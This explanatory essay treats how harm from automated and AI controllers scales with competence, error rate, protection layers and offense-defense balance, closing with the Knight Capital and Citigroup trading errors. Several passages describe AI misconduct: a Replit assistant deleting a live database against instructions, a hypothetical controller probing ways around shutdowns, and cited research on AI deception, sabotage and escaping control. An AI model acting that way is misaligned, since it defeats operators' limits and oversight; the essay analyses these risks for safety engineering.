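# Competence, error rate and harm when unreliable AI controls physical systems

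## The question, and how harm from an automatic system is counted

An automatic control system keeps a physical process within set limits without a person adjusting it by hand. In a town's water tank, for example, the level must stay between, say, two and eight metres. If it falls too low, the highest houses lose pressure, and if it rises too high, the tank overflows. A sensor measures the level, and a controller compares the reading with the two limits and starts or stops a pump. Engineers call this repeated cycle a control loop. The 2023 guide to the security of industrial equipment from NIST, the US standards agency, gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes, so even a small plant completes the loop a great many times a year.

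The controller at the tank is typically a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and commands pumps, valves and motors. A utility with thirty tanks spread over a county watches them from one room through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), a system that gathers readings from distant equipment and sends commands back. Operational technology is the general term for computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment.

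Suppose the level sensor sticks at five metres while the pump is running. The controller never receives a reading of eight, so it never stops the pump. A careful designer will have fitted a float switch near the rim that cuts the pump's power whatever the controller commands. The switch is a protection layer, meaning a device, limit or procedure that stops an error before it causes damage. It leaves the tank in a safe state, a condition that the system can stay in without causing harm, at least until the town uses up the water. NIST describes larger protection layers with their own sensors, logic and valves, and notes that designers often keep them independent of the ordinary controls. This independence matters because if the cut-off relied on the same stuck sensor, one fault would defeat both the controller and its protection. Engineers call that a common cause failure, a term that also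 covers one fault that disables several machines at once.

How much damage a wrong command can do depends on the controller's authority, which is how far and how fast it can change the process without anyone's approval. A PLC that controls one small pump may need hours to overfill a tank, and somebody may notice before then. A program that can open the main valves at all thirty sites has far more authority, even if its code is no more sophisticated.

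AI systems now drive cars, write and run software, and place trades, and some companies want to use them in control rooms. Doing these jobs well takes many right actions, but a single wrong one can cause harm. An operator deciding how much an AI system may do on its own needs to know whether the harm it causes grows with its competence or with its error rate.

### Competence, error rate, reliability and severity

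Competence is how hard a task a system can complete at its best. Error rate is the share of its consequential actions that are wrong. An action is consequential if it changes the process, so starting the pump counts but logging a reading does not. Higher competence does not necessarily mean a lower error rate. A program that plans a week of pumping around electricity prices is far more competent than a float switch but may well be wrong more often.

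Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system performs, including under faults and changed conditions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) uses the engineering definition, in which a reliable system performs its intended function over a stated period and under stated operating conditions. A claim of reliability therefore needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions and some evidence. An average score on a set of test tasks provides none of these by itself. In the paper's example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure and a language model presents it as current. A technician accepts it, which leads to the wrong action, although no single component appears to have failed.

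Two systems with the same error rate can also differ in reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note that accuracy does not distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. (An AI agent takes actions through software tools as well as producing text.) They measure the difference by running each task many times, finding the success rate p on that task, and averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed 90% of the time. An agent that always fails on the same tenth of the tasks scores 1, because its success rate on every task is either 1 or 0. An agent that fails one run in ten on every task scores 0.64. An operator can keep the first agent away from the tasks it gets wrong, but cannot avoid the second agent's failures this way because they can occur on any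 task.

Severity is the damage one wrong action does after the protections have acted. A working float switch limits the damage from a stuck sensor to a repair visit, but without one the street floods. The controller's mistake is the same in both cases, so severity depends as much on the plant as on the controller.

### Expected harm per year

The usual way to put these quantities together goes back to the engineers Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduce a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The answer is a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a measure of damage, and for them the whole list is the risk. Multiplying each probability by its damage and adding up gives the expected damage, which TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an engineering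 textbook, expresses in euros per year. For a system that takes many similar actions, the sum shortens to a product:

expected harm per year = exposure × error rate × severity

Exposure is the number of consequential actions the system takes in a year, and severity is the average damage per wrong action. Suppose a plant has a controller that takes 1,000 actions a year and gets 1% of them wrong, at $1,000 per error. The owner replaces it with a better one that gets only 0.1% wrong. Because the new controller is better, the owner has it take 100,000 actions a year, on equipment where an error costs $10,000.

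| Invented case | Decisions per year | Error rate | Cost per error | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old controller, small job | 1,000 | 1% | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Better controller, small job | 1,000 | 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Better controller, large job | 100,000 | 0.1% | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Old controller, large job | 100,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $10,000,000 |

The better controller makes a tenth as many mistakes per decision, but expected harm rises a hundredfold, from $10,000 to $1,000,000, because exposure grew by a factor of 100 and severity by a factor of 10. To keep harm at its old level in the large job, the new controller would have to be wrong only once in 100,000 decisions.

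The formula counts the harm a system causes but doesn't account for what the system replaced, so it can't settle whether the owner was foolish to use it. If the 100,000 decisions are new activity, the harm is new too, and the owner has to weigh it against what the activity earns. If somebody was already making those decisions with a 1% error rate, the new controller has cut expected harm from $10 million to $1 million.

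Kaplan and Garrick called the shortcut "probability times consequence" misleading, since it treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as equal whenever the products match. An expected loss of a million dollars a year can mean a hundred errors at $10,000 each, which a company can budget for, or one chance in a thousand of losing a billion, which may bankrupt it. They preferred a curve that shows the probability of exceeding each level of damage. The yearly average also hides whether errors share a common cause. If one faulty update makes all thirty tanks fail in the same minute, the average number of errors per year may be no higher than if the tanks failed one by one, but the repair crew can attend to only one of them at a time. Rabanser and colleagues base an agent's safety score on the same kind of product, the probability that it breaks a constraint multiplied by the expected severity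 when it does. They keep that score out of their overall average because they worry that good behaviour in 99% of cases would hide a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

A more practical difficulty is that hardly anyone records exposure for AI systems, as Pan and colleagues observe. A list of incidents gives the number of errors, but calculating an error rate also requires the number of actions.

### Competence or unreliability

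AI safety research states most clearly the view that harm increases with competence. In April 2025, Ryan Greenblatt gave three reasons for this view in Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* Redwood studies how to keep control of AI systems that might work against their developers, which is the most serious form of misalignment.

1. Systems with stronger hidden reasoning are more likely to become deceptive without anyone detecting it.
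2. People will use capable systems more, give them more means of acting and check them less, because doing so is productive.
3. A capable system that does turn against its developers is better at sabotage, at escaping their control and at gaining power.

Greenblatt expects the combined risk to climb steeply. For a company that makes no special effort against hidden misalignment, the post puts the danger from systems that triple the pace of AI research at about the equivalent of a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover. The figure is nearer 5% for systems that speed research up tenfold and 25% for systems that just manage to automate it fully. These are one researcher's very uncertain guesses about deliberate subversion, so they don't help estimate how often a pump controller will overfill a tank. But the point about use, means of acting and checking doesn't depend on bad intent, so it applies to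 any system that earns trust by being good at its job.

The AI company Anthropic made a similar argument in its April 2026 safety document for the model Claude Mythos Preview. It judged the model its best aligned so far, but thought the model probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but gets hired for harder climbs and takes clients to more dangerous places. Anthropic wrote that this wider scope "can more than cancel out an increase in caution".

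There is evidence from programming, though not from a plant, about whether people check a system less as they come to trust it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let the agent act without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so part of the change was from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The longest stretches of unattended work grew smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. This fits the competence argument only loosely, because the authority people granted seems to have followed their familiarity with the tool at least as much as its abilities.

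Human approval is a weak protection layer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request per session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic made it the default. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no project of their own to lose, so the human figure may be too low for people guarding something they care about. Still, one would expect people to block less after approving fifty requests. Less human checking therefore need not lead to more harm if a better check replaces it.

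The opposing view is that harm comes from unreliability. Rabanser and colleagues cite, among other failures, a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. The assistant was competent enough for the work but failed because its behaviour was not dependable, and a more dependable assistant with the same abilities would have done no damage. People who hold this view will want to measure and lower error rates and limit the harm each error can do, and will treat competence as secondary. A separate claim, the offense-defense asymmetry, is that damaging a system takes fewer abilities than running or protecting it. If so, even an incompetent AI with enough authority is dangerous.

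The formula shows why neither view is complete, since competence affects all three factors. It raises exposure because people give capable systems more work. It tends to lower the error rate on any fixed task, but owners then hand over harder tasks, and some of the gain disappears. It can raise severity, because a capable system gets more authority over more expensive equipment, or lower it, because the system may detect its own mistake and bring the process to a safe state. Harm rises with competence whenever exposure and severity together grow by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. In the invented example, they grew by a factor of a thousand while the error rate shrank by a factor of ten. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. If that holds in control rooms, lower error rates will do little to offset growth in exposure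 and severity.

However, exposure and authority grow only when somebody grants them. In the table, all the additional harm comes from the owner's decision to move the better controller to the large job. Engineers and regulators can constrain that decision with a deployment gate, a test or condition the system must meet before it gets more authority or exposure.

### How many error-free trials a low error rate takes

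An obvious gate is a trial run without errors. How long should it be? Suppose the true error rate is p and each decision is an independent trial. The chance of n decisions in a row without an error is (1 − p)^n. Set that chance at 5%, the usual threshold, and solve for n:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. If the error rate were p or worse, a run of 3/p decisions without an error would happen at most about one time in twenty, so after such a run one can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below p. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule, known as the rule of three, to surgeons who were reporting no deaths in their series of operations. They state it as a maximum risk of 3/n after zero events in n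 cases, for n above 30.

Showing that the error rate is below 1% takes 300 decisions without an error. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000, which is three years of work at the small plant in the example. The large job needs a rate of 0.001% to be as safe as the old one, and showing that takes 300,000 decisions. That would take three centuries at the small plant's pace and three years at the large job's, but a trial on the large job would already give the system the exposure that the trial was meant to justify. A single error during the trial raises the number of decisions needed to show a rate below p from about 3/p to about 4.7/p.

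A record with no errors can also leave much uncertain. *The First Positive*, a paper on medical testing, describes a test that gave no false positives in 13,000 cases. Its true false-positive rate could be anywhere from zero to 3 in 13,000. For the rare condition being tested, the chance that a positive result is correct could therefore be anywhere from 1.7% to 100%.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions the system will later work in. Three thousand decisions in a mild summer are poor evidence about a winter in which level sensors freeze. The trials must also be independent, which decisions that share a sensor are not, and the system must stay the same. Pan and colleagues treat evidence as out of date once the model, its data or its tools change, and call for new tests of whatever the change affects. For an AI system that is updated every few months, a three-year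 trial may never finish. An operator can gather trials more easily by letting the new controller recommend actions while the old one still runs the pump, but this does not test how the new controller would handle the results of its own mistakes.

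## Why damage usually takes less skill than operation, and what limits this

Suppose an AI system starts up a chemical plant by following a 1,000-step procedure that includes opening valves in the right order, starting pumps and holding temperatures. It gets each step right with a probability of 0.999. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of an error-free start-up is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. For 99% of start-ups to be error-free, the system would need an error rate of about 1 in 100,000 per step. Successful operation requires every step to be right, but a single wrong step may be enough to cause damage, such as leaving a valve shut while pressure builds up behind it.

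A plant with twenty valves, each either open or shut, has 1,048,576 possible combinations, of which the operating manual might permit a few dozen. A controller has to know the plant to stay within those few dozen, but not to leave them. This count exaggerates how easy it is to cause damage, though, because many of the forbidden combinations are useless but harmless. With all twenty valves shut, for example, the plant produces nothing but may well be undamaged.

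Some damage is also permanent. An operator who lets a tank rise too high can drain it again, but no command repairs a burst pipe. Safe operation therefore means avoiding a burst every day the plant runs. If the chance of a burst is 1 in 10,000 on any one day, the chance of at least one in thirty years is about two in three.

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that exploiting an existing weakness typically takes less coordination and planning than defending everything, so harmful uses of AI are often easier to develop than protective ones. Their example is disinformation made with deepfakes, not an attack on a physical system such as a pumping station, and they add that the same AI system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. An attacker must also find out which of the 1,000 steps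 matters, whereas a careless controller can get that step wrong by chance. Case evidence is needed to establish how much skill real attackers of industrial plants needed.

### What protection layers do to the arithmetic

In a plant with protection layers, damage needs several things to go wrong as well. Suppose the controller makes an error in one step out of 1,000, every error is dangerous, and two independent layers stand behind it, each of which fails once in 100 demands. Then

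chance of damage per step = 10⁻³ × 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷

Over the whole start-up, the chance of at least one error is still 63%, but the chance of damage is about 1 in 10,000. A mediocre controller in a well-protected plant therefore spoils many start-ups but very rarely breaks anything.

Engineers routinely do this multiplication in what they call layer of protection analysis. *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) applies it to a chemical reactor that could overflow and kill two or more people. The paper assumes that the ordinary controller fails about once in ten years, that the dike around the reactor fails to contain one spill in 100, and that the staff fail to step in one time in ten. Together, these rates give one uncontained overflow in 10,000 years, while the target is one in a million years. After adding the other ways an overflow can start, the paper finds that the plant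 needs a further safety system that fails at most once in 113 demands.

The multiplication is only valid if the layers fail independently. Engineers measure how far they do not by the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a common cause. If it is 10% for the two layers above, then

chance that both fail = 0.1 × 10⁻² + (0.9 × 10⁻²)² ≈ 1.08 × 10⁻³

With fully independent layers the chance of damage was 10⁻⁴, so the common cause makes damage roughly eleven times as likely. It accounts for nearly all of the new probability. A third layer with the same weakness would hardly help, because the common cause would disable it too.

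| State of the two layers | Chance that both fail on demand | Expected damaging errors per million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 10% of failures have a common cause | about 1 in 925 | 1.1 |
| One layer out of service, unnoticed | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| Both layers out of service | certain | 1,000 |

Ten per cent is not a pessimistic assumption. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviews some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It suggests beta factors (the share of failures that have a common cause) from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, where the industry's data handbook had assumed 5 to 7%. The installations differed a great deal, and some had no common cause failures in certain kinds of equipment. These figures describe components of the same kind, such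 as two shutdown valves, so a float switch and a dike should share fewer causes of failure. An AI controller checked by a second copy of the same model is probably closer to the two valves, because both copies learned from the same data and may miss the same thing.

Langner (2017), writing on industrial safety, describes the single failure criterion, which requires that the failure of any one component must not have unacceptable consequences. The rule is sensible, but many analysts consider only single failures. If asked what happens when another critical component fails at the same time, they may answer only that this is outside the assumption.

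### Random errors and aimed ones

All these figures assume that errors occur without regard to the protections. Frama-C's *Security and safety* (2012), a post from the makers of a software-checking tool, describes safety engineering as work against a "harsh but neutral universe". Under those conditions, even poor detectors are adequate if there are enough of them, because their probabilities of failure multiply. But someone who chooses the plant's state can look for a command that all the detectors miss.

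In *Programming Satan's Computer*, the computer scientists Anderson and Needham draw the same contrast between two machines. Murphy's computer goes wrong at random, while Satan's gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They were writing about the short exchanges of messages that cash machines and networks use to verify identity. These exchanges have only about two to five messages, but one published design contained a serious flaw that nobody noticed for twelve years. Another, which Needham had helped to devise, was already known to have a weakness when someone found a further attack on it, seventeen years after its publication.

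Gashi, Povyakalo and colleagues conclude in *Diversity for Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* (2014) that the designer of a machine with duplicate controls needs separate probabilities of joint failure for accidents, malice and a mixture of the two. In the mixed case, an intruder quietly disables one channel and waits for the other to fail by itself. This is the third row of the table, which a technician can also produce by forgetting to reconnect a float switch after a test. An intruder who controls both channels can produce the last row on a day they choose. Tantawy and colleagues added deliberate attacks to their reactor analysis. Because the ordinary controls and the safety system exchange data, their failures are then no longer independent, and the further safety system must now fail no more than about once in 500 demands, where the limit had been once in 113. The researchers estimated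 the attack probabilities behind that figure themselves, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

Layers still do some good against an intelligent opponent. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, compares attackers who try something different each time with attackers who also learn. If p is the chance that one layer fails against an attempt and n is the number of layers, the average number of attempts needed is roughly

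independent attempts: 1/pⁿ

an attacker who learns: n(1 − p)/p

The second formula assumes that an attacker who beats a layer does not have to beat it again. With two layers that each fail once in 100 attempts, this attacker needs about 200 attempts, while one who must beat every layer in the same attempt needs about 10,000. A third layer raises these figures to about 300 and a million. But each attempt also gives the defender a chance to catch the attacker. If the defender notices 5% of attempts, the chance of making all 200 unnoticed is roughly 1 in 26,000. Lohn concludes that modest improvements in the number of layers, their strength or the rate of detection can offset a very large growth in the number of attackers. The models are simplifications, though, and assume that defenders repair everything once they discover an attack.

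Driscoll, an engineer at Honeywell, argued in *The Intertwining of Safety and Security* (2016) that when the required failure rate is about one in ten million or lower, accidental failures are indistinguishable from malicious ones. Over that many demands, even a coincidence that looks like sabotage will eventually happen by chance, so a careful designer has to provide for it. Driscoll made one exception, for coordinated attacks on otherwise independent components. Multiplying the components' failure probabilities doesn't account for these attacks, because it assumes that the failures are independent.

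The arithmetic of steps, layers and common causes therefore applies unchanged to accidents, while choosing the moment and learning from failed attempts normally require an adversary. An AI system might act like an adversary without intending harm. If its goal is to keep the plant running and each automatic shutdown counts against that goal, it may try one way around the shutdown after another, much like Lohn's learning attacker. Greater competence would then make the protections weaker, and an error rate measured on ordinary tasks would not reveal this.

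### Processes that can stop and processes that cannot

Protection can also take less skill than operation if the process has a safe state. A float switch can do its job by stopping the pump, even though it cannot plan a week's pumping. Stopping a trading program from sending orders limits the loss but does not end it, because the firm still holds whatever the program has already bought and prices keep moving.

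An aircraft in flight has no safe shutdown state, and landing it safely takes most of the skills of flying. Whatever takes over from a faulty controller must be able to fly the aircraft, so it needs nearly as much competence as normal operation does.

The difference affects how much duplication a designer needs. Suppose two control channels are each wrong once in 100 times. If the machine has a safe state, it can stop whenever the channels disagree, so it does harm only when both are wrong at once, at most 1 time in 10,000. If the machine has to keep going, two channels are not enough, because a disagreement doesn't show which one is right. Designers usually add a third channel and take a majority vote, which fails when at least two channels are wrong, about 3 times in 10,000. The third channel lets the machine keep operating, but the risk of a wrong command is somewhat higher.

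*Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* (Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2016) studies a motor controller with three channels of this kind and notes that what counts as safe depends on the load the motor drives. Stopping a cooling pump, unlike stopping a conveyor belt, may cause harm. An adversary who can trigger the safe state can also halt production at will. A halt to a town's water supply is a nuisance for an hour but an emergency after a few days.

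### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

How hard it is to protect against an adversary also depends on how much each side spends. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how the offense-defense balance, the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them, changes when both sides invest more. Its simplest example is a border wall. A wall along half the border gives much less than half the protection of a complete one, because attackers can walk around the end. Partly because of the cost, France did not extend the Maginot Line, its eastern fortifications, along the Belgian border, and Germany invaded through the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done notably better if both countries had had twice the resources.

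They make the point exact with a model of software flaws. A system contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and repairs D, each searching at random. As long as neither side has found everything, the attacker can expect to end up with

A × (N − D)/N

usable flaws. Let N be 10 and both efforts equal. When each side finds one flaw, the attacker expects 0.9 usable flaws, because the defender has probably found a different one. At five each the figure peaks at 2.5, and at ten each it is zero, since the defender has repaired everything. More investment on both sides thus helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasion, where a larger army eventually leaves no thin stretch of front to break through.

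They give four conditions that together are enough to produce it. First, a point that the defender fully covers must be nearly safe. Second, the defender must be able to cover every point with enough investment. Third, at lower investment there must be gaps the attacker can exploit. Fourth, the success of the whole attack must depend on success at single points. Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because the defender cannot fill the sky with interceptors without them getting in each other's way. If each interceptor stops its missile half the time and both sides fire ten, five missiles get past on average, and if both fire a hundred, fifty do.

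Much of this carries over to a plant, where an owner covers the dangerous commands one at a time with limits and cut-offs. Suppose the owner has covered nine of ten such commands. A controller that issues one of the ten at random will pick the uncovered command one time in ten, but an intruder who knows the plant will pick it every time. Covering the last command therefore does far more against deliberate attempts to cause harm than against error. An owner may be able to cover every dangerous command for a tank with one pump. This is much harder for an AI system that writes and runs its own software, since new dangerous commands may appear as fast as anyone can cover them. Garfinkel and Dafoe's hopeful long-run case similarly requires defenders to find flaws faster than developers introduce new ones.

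The model's results are also most favourable for defenders who keep up with attackers. If the attacker finds all ten flaws and the defender finds only two, the attacker has eight left to use. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) discusses organisations that fall behind in this way, in contrast to companies that pay heavily for the newest defences. A county water utility is more likely to be among those that fall behind.

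### Whether the balance shifts at all

Some people in the debate over AI risk doubt that new technology much changes the balance between attack and defence. Between 1400 and 2013, the yearly share of people killed in war varied from roughly 1 to 100 per 100,000, with almost no long-run trend despite huge changes in weapons. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, but malicious software has not overrun the internet. Reading a human genome costs around a millionth of what it once did, with no visible increase in biological attacks. One proposed explanation is that attackers also have things to defend, such as the territory an invading state has taken or a hacker's own machines.

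Deaths in war are a poor measure of the balance between attack and defence, however, because they also depend on how many losses a nation will accept before it gives up. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the First World War as a case in which machine guns and barbed wire shifted the balance strongly towards defence, which the European powers had failed to foresee. It was still one of the deadliest wars on record. It is also not very reassuring that average deaths return to their old level in the long run if they vary a hundredfold in the meantime.

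A better objection is that people put at risk only what they think they can protect. Modern encryption gave defenders a large advantage, and online commerce grew under its protection. Without encryption, there would be much less online commerce to attack, and criminals might take about the same share of it. The same reasoning applies to industrial plants. If a utility has had few intrusions because its valves were never on a network, its record doesn't help predict what will happen once an AI system can operate them remotely.

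The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. It cites one study that finds that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it, and it lists many unanswered questions about how to steer the balance between attack and defence. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn points out that people use "offense-defense balance" to mean several things, including relative spending, the extent of damage and the difficulty of an attack. Lohn doubts that asking which side has the advantage is very useful, since the aim in either case is to improve the defender's position.

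The dispute hardly matters for accidents, because a stuck sensor does not adapt when the owner installs a second float switch. The new switch remains useful as long as someone maintains it and the plant stays the same. Its benefit can be lost if the owner uses the added safety to justify giving the controller larger pumps or more sites.

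## Two trading errors: Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022

Failures of automatic share-trading systems are unusually well recorded. Firms can measure the loss in money, and regulators who fine a firm usually publish the sequence of events, sometimes to the second. The systems also place orders so fast that an error can reach its full size within minutes. In 2012 the American broker Knight Capital traded shares by mistake for 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. In 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London business typed a number into the wrong box, and the firm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the orders. Neither case involved AI. The programs followed fixed rules, and human mistakes started both events.

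Stock markets differ from plants in ways that limit the comparison. Trading errors lose money rather than kill people, and much of the money goes to whoever was on the other side of the trade, whereas a burst pipe leaves everyone worse off. Prices can also recover within minutes, much faster than anyone can dig up a pipe. A plant tends to react more slowly than a market, which gives people more time to step in than they have at a trading firm. The two cases are more useful for showing how a wrong command led to damage, which limits stood in the way, and who could have stopped it. We can't calculate an error rate from them, because the regulators did not count the days on which the same systems worked.

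### Knight Capital: old code on the eighth server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its main programs was an order router called SMARS, which split each incoming order (the parent order) into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which sets out the findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the 2012 error to a feature that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

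The feature, called Power Peg, counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counting function to an earlier point in the router's program without retesting Power Peg. The old code could no longer stop sending orders once it started, but this did no harm for seven years because nothing switched it on.

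In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to open on 1 August. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once activated it. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight. The firm did not require a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the missed server.

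When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system recorded that they were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it did not own and would need to buy back. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading, and the price moved by more than 10%.

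From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the staff generally did not read them.

Once trading had started, technicians looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, which now activated Power Peg on those servers too, so the repair spread the fault, although undoing the latest change is often a sensible first response to a software fault. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders whatever their cause, but Knight had no written guidance on when to do that.

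Knight also had a $2 million limit on the internal account that received trades its systems could not match to a customer's order. No program stopped the router when the account went over that limit. Senior staff watched positions on a screen that gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, which they had to know already. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw a large position building up in the account when the market opened, but the account held positions from several sources, and they could not quickly tell where this one came from.

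Most of Knight's checks for mistaken orders came before the router. The 212 orders were genuine, so there was no reason for them to fail those checks. Knight had no adequate check after the router, not even one that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. The arrangement resembles a water tank with a carefully checked pumping schedule but no float switch at the rim.

### Citigroup: $58 million in the wrong box

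On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority, a British financial regulator, describes the error. The order-entry program had one box for the sale's value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the program created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion.

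The trader checked the size in a field that multiplied the number of units by a price from an outside data feed. The feed was unavailable, so the program used a price of −1 instead. The field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the sale the trader intended. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

The program then opened a single window with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Citigroup used hard blocks, which stopped an order outright, and soft blocks, which produced a warning that the trader could override. The trader could either cancel everything or override all the soft warnings together, and overrode them without reading the full list. A last window showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

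| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader created | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent to the execution system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Execution system refused | 7 | $7 billion |
| Entered the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Execution system suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
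| Sold before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Accounts of the error put the amount that got through at either $196 billion or $189 billion, depending on whether they count seven orders that were stopped at a later stage (see the table). Orders worth $196 billion left the order-entry program, but the execution system rejected those seven, worth $7 billion, because data was missing and some markets were closed for the holiday. The summary that the FCA published with its fine adds the seven to the hard-blocked orders, so it says $255 billion was stopped and $189 billion was sent to the algorithm.

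The algorithm split each of the orders, worth $189 billion in total, into small pieces and spread them over the day according to the usual volume of trading. During the selling, four automatic controls suspended 242 of the orders, for example because they were going out too fast or because a share's price had moved too far. Most of the orders had already sold a little by then. In just under 14 minutes the firm sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 0.3% of the mistaken basket. An index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

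The trader was the first person to discover the error. At 9:07 the trader checked the firm's positions, expecting a large holding that would gain if prices rose, and found a growing one that would gain if they fell. Cancelling the orders took several attempts, and the last order stopped at 9:10:30.

### Why the warnings failed and the hard blocks held

Nearly all the protection Citigroup got that morning came from controls that worked without anyone having to read a warning. Hard blocks stopped 56% of the basket and automatic suspensions stopped another 37%, while the warnings to the trader stopped none of it.

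One of the soft blocks applied to any basket worth more than $100 million. This basket was over 4,000 times that size, so the warning should have been very hard to ignore. But because market data was missing, it showed only a message that the total could not be found. The trader would also have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to see it, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large brokers. The missing data had therefore undermined both the trader's own check and the warning meant to back it up, so the two were much less independent than they looked.

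Traders were also used to dismissing such windows. In November 2020 another trader on the same desk closed a warning that turned out to matter, and said that the window appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. An internal audit that year found that nobody in the region was monitoring whether traders' overrides were appropriate. Similarly, the human testers in Anthropic's trial of permission requests blocked fewer dangerous commands as they received more requests.

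Warnings to other people were no more effective. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The desk was answering clients' questions about the fall in the market, and at one point called other desks and checked newswires to find the cause. A separate monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, then followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

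Hard blocks on individual orders can still let through a very large total. Citigroup's most effective hard block capped each share order at $2 billion, so the basket of 349 orders could have passed with a total value of up to $698 billion. A cap on each order would not have helped Knight, which lost money on millions of individually small orders, so both firms needed a limit on the total.

Citigroup already had such a limit in New York, where the equivalent desk had used a hard block on whole baskets since 2013. By 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The FCA found that the same block in London would have stopped every order, and Citigroup installed one 11 days after the error. Knight also had better protection elsewhere in the firm, where some strategies in one of its trading groups shut down automatically when they exceeded their loss limits. Both firms apparently had the skill to build the controls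 they were missing.

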